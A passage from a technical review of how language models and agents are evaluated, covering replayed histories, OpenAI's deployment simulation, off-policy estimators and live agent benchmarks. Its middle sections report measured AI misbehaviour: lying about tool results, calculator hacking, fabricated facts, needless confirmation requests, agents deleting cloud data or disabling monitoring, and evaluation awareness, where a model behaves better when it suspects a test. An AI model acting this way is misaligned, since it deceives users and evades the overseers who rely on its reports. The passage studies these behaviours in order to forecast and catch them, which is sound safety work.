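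A more accurate model would still produce some of these broken references. Only about half of the questions with a broken reference followed a wrong answer or a mistaken refusal. In 37.0%, the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question, and in 13.6% the recorded answer contained an extra detail that the next question relied on. Replaying a conversation therefore puts a model at a disadvantage when it departs from the recording, even if its answers are correct, much as matching a single recorded path does with web agents.

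The rewriting method fixes only broken references. A program works out what the pronouns and phrases in each question refer to, once using the gold history and once using the model's own answers. If the results differ, the method replaces the pronoun or phrase with the name from the gold history. For example, "How did it fare?" would become a question that names the song.

In a manual check, 72% of the questions the program flagged were invalid, and it flagged 72% of the questions it should have. It reworded 68% of the correctly flagged questions properly, so it repaired about half of those it was meant to repair. Some of the other rewordings were garbled, such as "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

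Rewriting helped less than the switch to predicted history. It moved no model's score by more than 1.4 points and left the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues also measured how often an automatic test ranked a pair of models in the same order as the human judges did on a given passage. Rewriting matched the judges more often than plain predicted history did for most pairs, but not when GraphFlow was compared with HAM or ExCorD. No automatic test reached 70% agreement for any pair. Standalone questions written by people did worse than the automatic rewrites in most cases because they were longer and included extra details that confused the models.

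### What a correct history gives away

Later comparisons with chatbots confirm that gold histories can hide differences between models. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on scripted conversations, first with their own earlier answers in the history and then with correct ones. On a task that required them to keep following instructions from the first turn, four open models scored between 3.2 and 5.3 out of 10 with their own histories and between 7.0 and 7.3 with correct ones, so nearly all the difference between them disappeared. When each turn was a separate task about the same document, the choice of history hardly affected the scores.

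Replacing GPT-4's own history with a correct one raised its score on the same task by only 0.2 points. Kwan and colleagues attribute this to its low error rate. But the correct answers were GPT-4's outputs after a human check, so the two histories must have been very similar. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how well strong models cope with their own mistakes.

Besides keeping errors out, a correct history gives the model worked examples. In a document-sorting task, Mixtral got 88% right with no history, 95% when the history contained earlier documents with correct labels, and 57% when those labels were random. A gold-history score can therefore be higher than anything the model would reach alone, even on its first attempt.

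Histories from another model have a less predictable effect. *RMTBench* (2025), a test of role-play, found that five models generally scored higher when ChatGPT-4o's replies replaced their own in the history. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tests whether agents keep track of a user's situation, compares two ways of reusing another model's conversation. One copies only the user's messages and lets the tested model write its own replies, while the other copies the whole conversation and tests only the last reply. Reusing another model's conversations raised or lowered scores substantially, depending on which model had supplied the recording. Letting the tested model write its own replies doesn't solve this, because the user's messages were responses to another model's replies.

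How much damage this does depends on the kind of conversation. In the chat logs that Huang and colleagues studied, more than a third of later messages needed no history, so they would still make sense however the model's answers changed. Other messages depend on what the model said earlier. One user asked for references to support a text, then complained, "The second one is not working." If the tested model has supplied different references, that complaint may no longer be true. Replay suits a series of questions about one document much better than a conversation in which the user keeps correcting the assistant's work.

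### Replaying recorded screens

The same idea is available for agents that operate phones. In Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, it serves both to train an agent and to test it, under the name "semi-online". The recordings come from AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks carried out by people, with a screenshot and an action for each step. A replay goes as follows:

1. The model reads the task, the current recorded screen and a history of its own earlier actions and reasoning.
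2. It writes some reasoning and names an action, such as a tap at a certain point.
3. The software compares this action with the expert's recorded action.
4. If they match, the model's own action and reasoning go into the history, and the next recorded screen appears.
5. If they don't match, the test stops. In training, the software can instead put the expert's action into the history and carry on from the next recorded screen, which the team calls a patch.

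With $a_t$ for the model's action at step $t$, $a_t^*$ for the expert's and $o_{t+1}^*$ for the next recorded screen, the rule for what the model reads next is

$$
o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1}^* & \text{if } a_t \text{ matches } a_t^* \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The metric built on this procedure is Semi-Online Performance, or SOP. If the model completes $s_i$ of the $n_i$ steps in task $i$ before its first mismatch, and there are $N$ tasks, then

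$$
\text{progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i = n_i]
$$

where $\mathbb{1}[s_i = n_i]$ is 1 if the model completed every step and 0 otherwise. The SOP score is the average of the two. UI-S1-7B, the agent that the team trained, reached 32.4% on progress and 16.3% on success. Live, it completed 34.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld. The success figure is far lower because only the recorded route counts.

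Every action that stays in the history has matched the expert's, so the model's own history differs from the recorded one mainly in its reasoning. That reasoning can be important because it may include information that the actions don't. For example, one AndroidWorld task requires the agent to look at a picture of a receipt in one app and type the details into a file in another. The agent's notes may include the price on the receipt, which a list of recorded taps doesn't contain.

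Experiments with patches suggest that the source of the reasoning a model is given also matters. All the agents were trained on 1,000 tasks. Without patches, the agent completed 30.0% of the AndroidWorld tasks. When training inserted the expert's actions after every mismatch, without reasoning, the completion rate rose to 34.5%. The rate was 32.8% when the agent being trained wrote reasoning for the expert's action, and 24.0% when a different model wrote it.

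### How well replay predicts live success

Lu and colleagues report that SOP predicts live AndroidWorld scores much better than the static test on AndroidControl does. In a linear fit, SOP scores account for 93.4% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores ($R^2 = 0.934$), compared with 47.0% for the static test ($R^2 = 0.470$).

The size of that advantage depends on which models are included. Across the six open models with published scores on all three tests (counting UI-S1-7B but not its training variants), $R^2$ is about 0.7 for SOP and 0.5 for the static test. Adding a seventh model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has no published static score, lowers the SOP figure to about 0.6. Its SOP score is almost the same as that of the 7-billion-parameter version (14.0 against 13.6), but it completed 31.5% of the live tasks, compared with 22.0%. The larger model may be better at finding other routes or recovering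 from mistakes, neither of which raises an SOP score.

In one comparison, AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched slightly more steps than UI-S1-7B on the static test (69.2% against 68.2%) but completed less than half as many live tasks (16.4% against 34.0%). SOP ranked the models in the same order as the live test, with success rates of 10.6% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B and 16.3% for UI-S1-7B.

Unlike the static test, SOP keeps the model's own history and stops at the first mismatch instead of averaging the score over all steps. Either difference could improve the prediction. A static test that also stopped at the first mismatch would show how much the history contributes, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

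*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, the study of six models whose static and live rankings agreed only loosely, provides a cleaner comparison. Its procedure, SOEval, runs every recorded task to the end. If the model's action matches the recorded one, SOEval adds the model's action and reasoning to the history; otherwise, it adds the recorded step. The score is the share of steps matched, as in the static version, so only the history differs.

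With this procedure, $R^2$ with AndroidWorld rose from 0.48 to 0.62, a much smaller gain than the one reported for SOP. The gain is also uncertain because the study lists two SOEval scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.7% and 54.8%, and using the lower one would reduce $R^2$ to about 0.54. The team recommends SOEval as a step-level approximation, "not as a substitute for full online evaluation".

The average score changed little, but results at single steps changed much more. GUI-Owl-7B matched 65.5% of steps with recorded histories and 67.4% with SOEval. Its answer to each of 3,438 steps was then sampled hundreds of times. The probability of the right action rose by an average of 0.45 at steps where the model's own history helped, and fell by an average of 0.39 where it hurt. The gains came mostly at steps where the model had been unreliable, often because it had to combine information from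 several earlier screens. Most of the losses were at steps it had already handled well, where the extra text seems to have been a distraction.

### Off the recorded path

Neither SOP nor SOEval tests whether an agent can recover from a mistake. If the agent opens the wrong menu, no recorded screen shows its contents. SOP ends the task at that point, so it would favour agent A from the earlier example over agent B, which makes more mistakes but usually repairs them. SOEval erases the mistake from the agent's history and puts the agent back on the correct screen. In conversation replay, by contrast, wrong answers stay in the history and can cause further errors, although the recorded user never reacts to them.

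Recording several routes, as *MobiBench* does, helps with part of the problem. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that assist older people, annotators completed each task in several valid ways. Software then merged matching screens into a graph, with the recorded actions as links between them. An agent passes if its actions lead to the final screen by any path through the graph, including one that combines parts of different recorded routes. The test can therefore show screens that match the agent's own actions in more than one correct solution, without the changing content and login problems of real apps.

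The graph still has no paths in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers. Testers could record some common mistakes and how to recover from them, but they would have to guess which mistakes a new model will make. To test recovery from any mistake an agent might make, they need an environment that responds to whatever the agent does.

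## Recorded deployments continued by a new model

Before OpenAI releases a chat model, it takes conversations that people had with the previous model, keeps everything up to one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. The context is static because it contains none of the new model's own replies, whereas the replay methods keep recorded questions or screens and let the model fill in its own history. The context also includes the previous model's mistakes and the users' reactions to them, so it isn't a gold history.

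### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a model will misbehave once people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, describes the steps for a candidate model $X$ whose predecessor $Y$ is already in use:

1. Pick user messages at random from $Y$'s recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
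2. Have $X$ write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the responses for each known kind. The share that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with $X$ in the same way and compare the rates.

Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of histories in $Y$'s deployment and $D_X$ the distribution in $X$'s. Let $q(h, a)$ be 1 if response $a$ to history $h$ shows the misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. If the test environment is perfect, the forecast $r(X \to Y)$ and the real rate $r(X)$ are

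$$r(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(\cdot \mid h)}\big[q(h,a)\big], \qquad r(X) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_X}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(\cdot \mid h)}\big[q(h,a)\big]$$

The same model writes the responses and the same rule scores them, so only the histories differ. Ross and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they averaged a learner's error over the situations the expert reached and over those the learner reached.

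The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

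The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. One comes from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other, the previous-rate forecast, is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so that test could not detect a change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes of any size, they were right in 20 and 16 cases respectively. Deployment simulation predicts the direction by comparing simulated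 rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across three releases, forecast and real rates correlate at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the real rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

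The team had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous-rate forecast for GPT-5.4. The data did not support it. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average ($p = 0.66$). Six of the categories show why, with rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
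| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lies about tools, which the previous-rate forecast could not do because it assumes no change. The simulation also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, but their rate rose slightly. This error roughly cancelled the accuracy it had gained over the previous-rate forecast on lies about tools.

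Simulation did better than the previous-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this split before release, because nobody knows which rates will change, but the developer can see which changes the simulation forecasts. In 8 categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold, and the real rate then moved in the forecast direction in 5 of them.

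The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The search for new misbehaviour handled calculator hacking better. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later audited simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found that the audit would have caught it before the release. Because this is only one fairly common behaviour, it is limited evidence of what else an audit would catch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

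The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved its software and registered a second set in April, still without having looked at the outcomes. It corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes. In the corrected analysis, simulation beat the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers do not treat this as a confirmed result.

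### Old histories and imperfect environments

A forecast can miss for two reasons. The older model's conversations may differ from the ones the new model will have, or the test environment may differ from the real product. After the release, the team could separate these errors by running a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote responses in its own conversations. With $X$ for GPT-5.4 and $Y$ for GPT-5.2, the total error is a product:

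$$\underbrace{\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)}}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)}}_{\text{error from the histories}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{error from the environment}}$$

The two simulated rates in the middle factor use the same model and environment, so they can differ only because of the histories or chance. In the last factor, both sides use histories from the same deployment. If the environment were perfect, a model that rewrote its own responses would misbehave as often as it did the first time.

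An accurate forecast doesn't show that either the old histories or the test environment is sound, because their errors can cancel. If the old histories doubled a rate and the test environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, and histories can account for a factor of 2.5 at most, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that the main cause was its sampling software, which differed from the real product's software and which the team has since changed. Tools are another likely cause, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages and calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool.

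Typical errors are much smaller than these. OpenAI gives a median of 1.5-fold for all its forecasts and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times as large. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the report released with the model, OpenAI again measured the environment's contribution to the error, this time by having GPT-5.5 rewrite responses in its own conversations. The median error was again 1.5-fold, with no contribution from old histories. Some of these errors could be due to chance, but several were too large for that.

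The figure of 2.5 probably overstates the effect of reading another model's replies. Conversations with GPT-5.4 also took place months after those with GPT-5.2, when people may have asked about other things. The researchers found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under the same model than they did from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during those weeks. Unless the effect of the later date happened to offset the effect of reading the older model's replies, the replies account for only part of the 2.5.

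Even so, a 2.5-fold error would matter to someone deciding whether to release a model. Only six of the 20 rates changed by more than that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an error of this size could hide most of the real changes. The researchers suggest taking histories from the few weeks before a release, which should reduce this part of the error.

They also tried simulating several turns instead of one, so that the new model's own replies would enter the history. This brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. They give no figures. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain, or a poorly simulated user may have cancelled one out.

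### Why chat is the easier case

For chat, these results count against the strong claim that static inputs cannot capture how a model behaves. If the new model's own earlier replies had a large effect on its misbehaviour, histories written by GPT-5.2 should have produced large errors for GPT-5.4. Those errors were at most 2.5-fold, much smaller than the errors caused by imperfect copies of the product's software and tools.

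Several features of the experiment favour static histories. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related and probably make similar mistakes, so the old conversations contain roughly the same mix of contexts with and without errors as the new model would produce. In a chat, the user writes every other turn and sets the topic whichever model replies. The graders look for faults in a single response, such as a made-up fact, rather than checking whether a long task succeeded.

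The risk for a whole conversation also differs from the rate per response. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2% of responses. If those lies were independent, about 10% of 50-response conversations would contain at least one. If they cluster in a few conversations where something has already gone wrong, far fewer conversations are affected, but each contains more lies. Deployment simulation can't distinguish these cases, because it generates one response per conversation.

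Long agent tasks differ in a more basic way, because the recorded history covers only what came before the user's request, and a coding agent may then issue hundreds of commands before it replies. Once the new model issues a command that the old one didn't, the recorded results no longer apply and the test software has to supply new ones. Most of what the agent reads then depends on its own actions. That part of the context belongs to the environment in the decomposition above, and the environment produced the largest errors. The small error from using old histories is therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be for agents.

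### Coding agents with simulated tools

OpenAI has tested the method on this harder case, using about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees worked with Codex. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, and rebuilding the exact state of those systems is often impossible. The team instead had GPT-5.4 write the result that each command would have returned. It gave this tool simulator four kinds of help:

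- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result and a similar command gets a plausible one;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need outside systems;
- a searchable collection of commands and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the same history with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The simulated continuation passed for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds. A judge that was guessing would be fooled 50% of the time. The real continuation came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5, which could only have made the judge's task easier.

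A score near 50% means this judge could not tell the difference, but a wrong result can still look realistic. If the simulator reports a pass for a test that would have failed, the session may look normal while the agent's later behaviour changes completely. The researchers also note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. New kinds of misbehaviour may well arise on such paths.

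A better check is to compare simulated misbehaviour rates with real ones. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, the two agreed to within roughly the margin of error. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a forecast, based on simulation, that the new GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began to use the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Some of the histories came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test did not rely only on histories from an older model. The simulated sessions passed for real 42% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge this time.

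OpenAI has kept using the method, but it has not been able to check every forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated the model's rates from conversations with GPT-5.4. It later changed the simulation software so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

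### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models are also less likely to recognise a test when the history is real rather than invented. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The team measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. It asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and searched it for reasoning about oversight more generally.

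| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Six other groups of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

SWE-bench, one of the six groups, is a live test, yet the judge recognised it as a test every time. The judge seems to have relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Making a test responsive does not make it look real, and recorded conversations looked far more realistic to the judge than the live tests did.

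In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the figures do not measure whether a model notices that another model wrote its earlier turns.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own product. To test whether outsiders could use the method, the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data to 2.44-fold with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

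Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between rates measured on WildChat and real-world rates. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although the original conversations could not have contained this behaviour. A model can therefore show a new fault when it continues a conversation recorded with a much older model.

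WildChat is a weak test of whether it matters which model wrote the earlier replies. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, so the new model read at most one earlier reply. The method also did worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

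Sheahan and Carroll then compared models from four developers. They had 15 models continue 10,000 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented conversations of several turns. Ranking these 11 by how often their responses were flagged gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The close match is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke rare and serious misconduct, while the WildChat test uses single responses to old chats. The researchers offer two explanations that they cannot yet tell apart. The WildChat responses may reflect a general tendency that also governs serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

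### Estimating from logs by weighting

Deployment simulation still has to run the new model in some kind of environment. Off-policy evaluation tries to do without the environment by estimating how well a new agent would do from runs that an older one has already completed. The simplest method, importance sampling, uses the weight introduced with the two quantities at the start, which is the product of the per-step ratios $r_t$ between the new agent's probability for the logged action and the old agent's. If the old agent $\pi_b$ produced $n$ runs, the estimate for the new agent $\pi_e$ is

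$$\hat{J}(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,R(\tau_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of run $i$. Runs that the new agent would be more likely to produce count for more. The estimate is right on average, as long as the old agent had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

The trouble is how widely the estimate varies around that average. Under the old agent, the average of $r_t$ is always 1, because the old agent's probabilities cancel:

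$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r_t] = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid h_t)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a \mid h_t)} = 1$$

The average of $r_t^2$, called the second moment, is larger than 1 whenever the agents differ. Suppose that it is $m$ at every step and that the steps are independent. Then the second moment of the whole weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2] = m^T$$

With $m = 1.2$ and 50 steps, this is about 9,100. By a common rule of thumb, the number of equally informative live runs is the number of logged runs divided by this figure, so 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as one live run.

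The second moment $m$ can reach about 1.2 without the agents being very different, for example when the old agent chooses between two tools with equal probability and the new one picks the first tool 72% of the time. In real runs the steps are not independent, so the growth may be faster or slower, but the weights still multiply.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the curse of horizon and notes that it limits the method to new agents that are very close to the old one. In its example, the old agent acts completely at random and the new one always does the same thing in the same situation. With two options at each step, only about one in a million logged runs of 20 steps would match the new agent's choices throughout, and all the others would get a weight of zero. The random runs contain plenty of information about what each action leads to, but weighting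 whole runs throws it away.

A variant weights situations instead of runs. Each weight is how often the new agent would reach a situation and take a certain action there, divided by how often the old agent did, which avoids the long product. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the old agent never reached a situation, collecting more of its runs still does not guarantee that the estimate approaches the right answer. For a language model, the situation includes the whole text of the history, so two runs rarely share a situation after the first few steps.

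### Combining a grader with weighted corrections

Doubly robust estimators rely less on the weights. They start with a cheap prediction and use the logged data only to correct its errors. In the version for single replies that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, discuss, an automatic grader $\hat g$ scores $N$ replies $\tilde y_j$ by the new model to prompts $\tilde x_j$. People have given true scores $g^*$ to $n$ replies $y_i$ by the old model to prompts $x_i$. The estimate is

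$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_e(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(y_i \mid x_i)}\,\big(g^*(x_i, y_i) - \hat g(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because only the grader or the weights need to be right. If the grader is always right, the correction is zero and the weights don't matter. If the grader is biased but the weights are right, the correction removes the bias on average.

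The weights also fail for long texts. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a single reply has the same problem as a 50-step run. Nearly all the ratios are close to zero, so the correction vanishes and the grader's bias remains. Occasionally, one ratio is enormous and dominates the estimate. The formula also requires token probabilities, which many developers don't publish.

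Xiang and colleagues replace the ratios with weights based on meaning. Their method turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then weights the human-graded replies to resemble the new model's replies as closely as possible, using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A graded reply counts for more if the new model tends to say similar things, even if it would never use the same words.

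They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer one model's replies over those of its opponents. With a weighted combination of small models as the grader, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
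| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 15.3 | 22.8 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The method's advantage over doubly robust estimation depends on how it represents meaning. When the method used simple word counts, doubly robust estimation was equally accurate in one of four comparisons and slightly more accurate in another.

OTROPE reduces the need for human grading, but it does not solve the problem of model-dependent context. Both models answer prompts from the same source, and the new model must write its replies before OTROPE can estimate their quality. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

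### A learned environment

Liu and colleagues, whose notation for whole runs appeared at the start, deal with several steps by learning an environment from the logs. Their method, ADWM, works as follows:

1. Train a world model on the old agent's runs. This is a program that predicts what the agent will observe next, given the history and the latest action.
2. Show a predicted observation to the new agent, in a form that it can read, and let the agent choose an action.
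3. Predict the next observation and the reward, and repeat until the program predicts that the task has ended.
4. Average the total reward over many such runs.

The contexts therefore depend on the new agent's actions, although no real website or tool is involved. The world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines a numerical summary of the whole observation. A language model would instead write the observation word by word, so an early mistake could cause errors in the rest of the page. The diffusion model's errors can still build up from one step to the next.

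ADWM also steers each predicted observation towards ones that lead to actions to which the new agent assigns a high probability. In a real environment, the next web page depends on what the agent has clicked, not on the probabilities it will assign later, so the steering could distort the estimate. In a small trial, however, removing the steering lowered the rank correlation with real performance from 0.90 to 0.30 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 1.00 to 0.90 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

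Liu and colleagues compared ADWM with older estimators in six set-ups on four agent benchmarks. The importance weights in these runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. ADWM's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance, compared with −0.15 for doubly robust estimation and −0.61 for importance sampling, which was worse than guessing. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, reached 0.48, but some of its high scores came from rounding errors when the weights became too small for the computer to represent.

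The test was easier than choosing between two good agents. In five of the six set-ups, the researchers ranked five versions of one agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. An estimator can order these correctly if it detects that random actions do harm. With only five versions per set-up, the margins of error are very wide; for one set-up, the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the predicted success rates are accurate.

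Liu and colleagues suggest using ADWM to rank candidates from existing logs, then running only the best ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in the real environment.

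## Live test environments and how they are graded

A fully live test puts the agent in a working environment, whereas a learned environment such as ADWM only predicts what a website or an app would return. In a live test, the agent's mistakes have consequences and it can try to repair them. The test needs a starting state that the tester can restore, tools that change the state, a rule for ending the run, and a grader that checks whether the agent did the task.

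### Restoring the start and checking the end

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, built 116 tasks in 20 real apps on an emulated phone. Each run goes as follows:

1. The software draws the details of the task, such as the number and text for a message, at random from a numbered seed. The same seed always gives the same details.
2. It sets the clock to 15 October 2023 and puts the apps and their data into the state that the task requires.
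3. The agent looks at the screen and taps, swipes or types until it finishes or reaches a step limit, typically twice the number of steps that human annotators needed.
4. The software inspects the phone to see whether the task succeeded, then clears up for the next one.

When the task is to send a text message, the grader checks the phone's message database for the right words sent to the right number. It doesn't check which screens the agent visited, so an agent can take a different route or correct a mistake and still get credit. Where the database is impractical to inspect, the grader reads the final screen instead. If a task combines two goals, such as writing a note and then texting its contents, the agent earns half the credit for each.

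A check of this kind can miss side effects. An agent that sent the message to both the right person and a stranger would still pass, unless the check also covered extra messages. A tight step limit favours agents that rarely make mistakes over agents that repair them, because a recovery that exceeds the limit counts as a failure.

### Milestones on the way

A grader can check for particular events during a run without prescribing every step. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and was one of the first tests of tool use designed to be on-policy. Earlier tests such as API-Bank and ToolTalk had models continue dialogues written in advance. ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. A language model plays the user and ends the run by calling a special tool.

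Many of the tools depend on a shared state that other tools can change. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. The first attempt returns a connection error, and the agent has to switch the service on and try again. In a harder version, low battery mode prevents the agent from switching the service on, so it has to turn that mode off first. The user mentions none of this. If the test used a fixed recording of someone who had switched the service on at the start, no model would encounter the error.

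The milestones for the simpler version are:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Each milestone $k$ has a similarity measure $\text{sim}_k$, which gives every turn of the run a value between 0 and 1. The grader then looks for the assignment $f$ of turns to the $K$ milestones that gives the highest average while respecting the required order:

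$$\text{score}_{+} = \max_{f}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{sim}_k\big(f(k)\big)$$

Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. Any match with a minefield reduces the score for the whole run to zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for finding it, and it hits a minefield if it invents a time and calculates with it.

Milestones allow partial credit and show where a run failed, but they can penalize an agent that completes the task in another valid way. For example, if a messaging task has a milestone for searching the contacts, an agent that finds the number in an old message loses credit even though the new message arrives.

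### Making the context grow

Neither of these tests controls how much the agent has to read. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, vary this while keeping the task the same. They took 15 tasks involving services such as email, online shops and databases, and replaced the online services with local copies that offer the same tools and return data in the same format. They then filled the copies with more or less data. To measure the size of an environment, a script calls the tools, collects everything that an agent would need to read and counts the tokens. There are seven sizes, with 75 runs per model at each, and the grader compares the final state with the correct one. The table gives the share of tasks completed at four of the sizes:

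| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
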